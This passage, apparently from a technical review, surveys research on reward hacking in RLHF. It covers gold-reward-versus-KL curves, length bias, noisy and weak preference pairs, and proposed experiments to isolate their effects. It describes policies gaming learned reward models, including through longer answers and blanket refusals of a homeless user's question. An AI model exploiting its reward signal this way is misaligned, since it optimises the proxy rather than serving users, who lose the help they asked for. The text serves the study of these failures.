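| Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data | Disagree about the policy's highest-scoring responses | Agree about them |
| Length and formatting during policy training | No consistent trend | Grow steadily |
| Gain in score among responses of equal length | Most of the total gain | Little of the total gain |
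| Removing weak pairs | Raises the best gold reward | Lowers it |

Bai and colleagues' test with two half-datasets can therefore detect memorised noise but may miss a cue that runs through the whole dataset.

The two causes can also overlap. Annotators who see little difference between two responses may pick the longer one. If they do, the reward model learns to favour length from the weak pairs, and removing those pairs would weaken this bias. The earlier audit of what the kept and dropped labels favour can detect this before any training.

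### Gold reward against KL divergence

The standard test for hacking, which comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022, plots gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Human judgments at every point would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each small model, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

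The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gains. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) With best-of-n, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 at a KL divergence of 4 and is back to its starting value by 16. If a better treatment of weak pairs lowered β to 0.2, the peak would rise to 1.25 and occur at a KL divergence of 6.25.

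The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no noise, yet hacking still occurred. Cleaning the labels can therefore reduce hacking but can't be expected to eliminate it.

With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more pairs led to a higher gold reward and less hacking, but four passes through the same pairs did no better than one. A filter that removes half the data could therefore do harm just by leaving fewer pairs, which is another reason to compare the filtered data with a random sample of the same size.

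In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't help. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so curves from the two methods shouldn't share a plot.

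Reward hacking also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates instead of gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Adding the amount of data to the curve

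Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They treat the task as choosing among responses whose true rewards are normally distributed, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

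The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information to use and may lower the gold reward.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. These results clearly favour slow growth but hardly distinguish √log M from log M.

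If the law holds, discarding data does little harm. Cutting 300,000 pairs to 150,000 lowers √log M from 3.55 to 3.45, or about 3%, and lowers the useful KL budget by 0.7. A filter's effect on the reward model would then depend more on which pairs it removes than on how many. But Aouad and colleagues changed M by adding or removing whole prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so every dataset had the same mix of close and clear pairs, which a filter changes.

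### Running the test

1. Train one reward model on all the data, one on the treated data and, if the treatment removes pairs, one on a random sample of the same size. Keep the base model and settings the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
2. Start with best-of-n, which needs no policy training. Generate a few hundred responses to each of a set of new prompts and let every reward model choose from the same responses. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for every reward model, so the curves line up automatically. It is 1.8 when n is 16 and 5.0 when n is 405.
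3. Then train a policy against each reward model, and continue well past the point where the gold reward stops rising. Best-of-n can't reveal harm from a treatment that changes only the size of the gaps, as a constant margin can.
4. At each checkpoint, record the KL divergence, the reward model's score, the gold reward, the average length, and the number of headings and list items per response.
5. Compare how high each gold curve peaks and at what KL divergence. Repeat the comparison among responses of similar length, in case the gold model also favours long ones.
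6. Ask people to compare responses from around each peak.

The gold model should not have been used to clean the data, and it should have been trained on different data. Otherwise it may share the errors that the test is meant to find.

### Evidence on memorised noise

In their 2024 study of HH-RLHF, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty against five reward models. One reward model used standard training, and another added margins based on the ensemble's gaps. The other three adjusted suspect labels. One reversed them, one reversed them and added margins, and one added margins and smoothed the labels of pairs with negative gaps.

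The KL divergence rose fast and erratically late in training with the standard and margin-only reward models, but steadily with the other three. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the policies' text is, followed the same pattern.

In one published example, a user wrote that they were homeless and wanted to live in a Walmart. The policy trained on the standard reward model replied only that it was an AI and couldn't answer, while the policy trained with smoothed labels advised against the plan and suggested local services. The standard policy may have gone wrong by learning to give blanket refusals, which are a plausible way to exploit labels that favour harmless answers, but one chosen example is weak evidence.

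The training curves are only suggestive, for the same reason. A jump in KL divergence shows that a policy is changing quickly, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues didn't plot a gold reward to show whether the policy was getting worse. Smaller reward gaps probably don't explain the steadier training, because reversing the labels on the weakest tenth of pairs moved the reward model's probabilities towards 0 and 1 sooner than standard training did.

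These treatments also targeted labels that the ensemble contradicted, not near-ties. In a separate test on a tenth of the data with gaps close to zero, smoothing the labels barely changed the reward model's accuracy, and adding a margin improved it slightly.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, separated ambiguous pairs from suspect ones by tracking each pair's loss over several passes through the data. They defined three groups. Robust pairs had a consistently low loss. Non-robust pairs had a high loss, and the model usually ranked the responses against the label. Ambiguous pairs had a loss that varied widely, and the model ranked them no better than chance. Many of them were hard for people to judge too. The researchers trained reward models on half-size subsets of each kind, then trained policies against those reward models. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses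 with reference answers. The table counts a tie as half a win.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| All | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Non-robust | 45.2% | 57.0% |
| Ambiguous | 39.0% | 52.7% |

GPT-4 judged the policy trained with the robust subset, which contains the easier pairs, to be better than the one trained with the full dataset on both kinds of prompt. Oddly, the ambiguous subset did worse than the non-robust one, whose labels should be more harmful. This may be because of how the researchers formed the subsets. If each was half of the dataset, the three must have overlapped, and the non-robust half probably contained many sound labels.

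The bottom row shows the result of training a reward model almost entirely on ambiguous pairs. The effect of removing only those pairs is unclear, because the robust subset also leaves out the non-robust pairs. The comparison has no KL or length measurements, so the robust policy may have won partly by writing in a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

The same researchers then built Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. For each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, normally 80% of the batch, and the other model trains on them. Both models see the clearest pairs first. On the original HH-RLHF labels, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 77.6%. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, it raised accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%, while a single model that filtered its own batches reached only 67.6%. The 6.8-point gap between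 the two methods indicates how much accuracy circular filtering can lose. Collaborative Reward Modeling is still a signed filter, so it will also tend to drop sincere minority labels that both models contradict.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model rather than the preference pairs. The model describes each response with about a thousand non-negative factors. It multiplies each factor by a weight that is the same for all responses, then adds up the results. Training penalises factors and weights that deviate from a distribution in which most are near zero. This should make it harder for the model to memorise the quirks of individual pairs.

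The best-of-n test used 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. Among the reward models built on Google's Gemma 2, the standard model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but those responses had the lowest gold reward. The new model's chosen responses had the highest gold reward. However, the gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the tested models' training pairs, so it may share some of their biases.

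A human check partly addresses this. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses, each with one response from the policy trained on the new reward model and one from the policy before this training. They preferred the trained policy's response 51% of the time and judged 18% of the pairs to be ties. This shows that training improved the policy, but not that the new method reduced hacking, because the experts didn't see responses from a policy trained on a standard reward model.

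### Evidence on surface cues

There is little direct evidence that reward models learn surface cues from easy pairs. Most of it comes from a reward model that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on only the strongest tenth of pairs. The model overfitted, and they concluded that it had learned surface patterns. Soft labels improved its accuracy considerably, but margins alone added little because these pairs already had large gaps.

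The strongest pairs offer easy shortcuts. In the example about a singer's home address, one response begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", so a model could predict the label from the first word alone. But the researchers didn't measure length or formatting in this experiment, and they didn't train a policy on the resulting reward model. The result shows that the reward model overfits, and "surface patterns" is their interpretation of why.

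Research on length shows how much damage a surface cue can do once a policy trains on it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model on three datasets. They grouped responses into 20-token bands by length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The average rise, weighted by the number of responses in each band, is the part of the gain that isn't due to longer responses.

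| Dataset | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices between answers) | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (votes on technical answers) | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD (machine-labelled conversations) | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT policy produced even longer responses but won only 48% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply favoring length.

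Balancing the training pairs by length removed the WebGPT reward model's reliance on length, but left it little better than chance at predicting preferences. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Singhal and colleagues hadn't filtered out the weak pairs, so a reward model can come to rely heavily on length without any filtering. Noisy labels may even encourage this, because a model can still learn a simple cue when noise hides subtler differences.

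Later work suggests that newer methods reduce reward models' reliance on length without eliminating it. Duan and colleagues tested their model on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a standard reward model. But the new model's accuracy on these pairs was only 36.3%, up from 33.6%, so it still ranked the worse response higher almost two-thirds of the time.

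Controlling length doesn't necessarily stop reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length penalty changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but didn't prevent its later decline, and may have made that decline worse. Smaller models and policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. A developer who tests a filter only on a small model could therefore overestimate how much the filter would affect length in a larger one.

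### Comparisons that isolate weak pairs

Many tests of label noise reverse labels at random, including those by Zhang, Jing and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues. A method can do well on such tests by spotting labels that contradict clear preferences, but still not help with near-ties.

Aouad and colleagues used more realistic noise in a second set of experiments, drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold model's scores. The chance that a label contradicted the gold ranking was 45% at a score gap of 0.2, 10% at a gap of 2.2 and under 1% at a gap of 5. In total, 33.6% of labels differed from the noise-free ones. The starting weights, the order of the pairs and the test responses stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the label noise, which falls mainly on weak pairs.

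The peak gold reward still followed the slow growth the researchers had predicted, although the fit was a little looser. For the smallest model, √log M explained 95.1% of the variation and log M explained 95.4%. Reward models can evidently keep learning from data with many unreliable weak pairs, but the researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more data. They didn't try removing the weak pairs, and they tested best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy.

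Among the experiments with human labels, Lin and colleagues' test of their absolute filter comes closest to isolating the effect of weak pairs, because they compared each filtered set with a random sample of the same size and trained a policy on each. The policies trained on filtered data won more often. But a win rate at one point in training doesn't show where the gold reward peaks, or whether the filtered policies won by writing longer answers.

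A developer could fill this gap with the pairs and gold model from a setup like Aouad and colleagues', where the true gap of every pair is known. It would take four reward models:

- **All pairs, noisy labels.** This is the baseline.
- **The half with the largest true gaps, noisy labels.** This removes the weak pairs.
- **A random half, noisy labels.** This controls for the smaller dataset.
- **All pairs, with the noise removed from the weak half only.** This keeps the weak pairs but corrects their labels.

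If noise in the weak pairs causes hacking, the model trained with corrected labels should reach a higher gold reward than the baseline. If models also learn distinctions from weak pairs that they can't learn from clear ones, it should also beat the model trained without weak pairs, especially at high KL divergence, where most of the competing responses are good and differ only slightly. If removing weak pairs makes a model rely more on surface cues, the model trained on the largest gaps should choose longer responses than the model trained on the random half.
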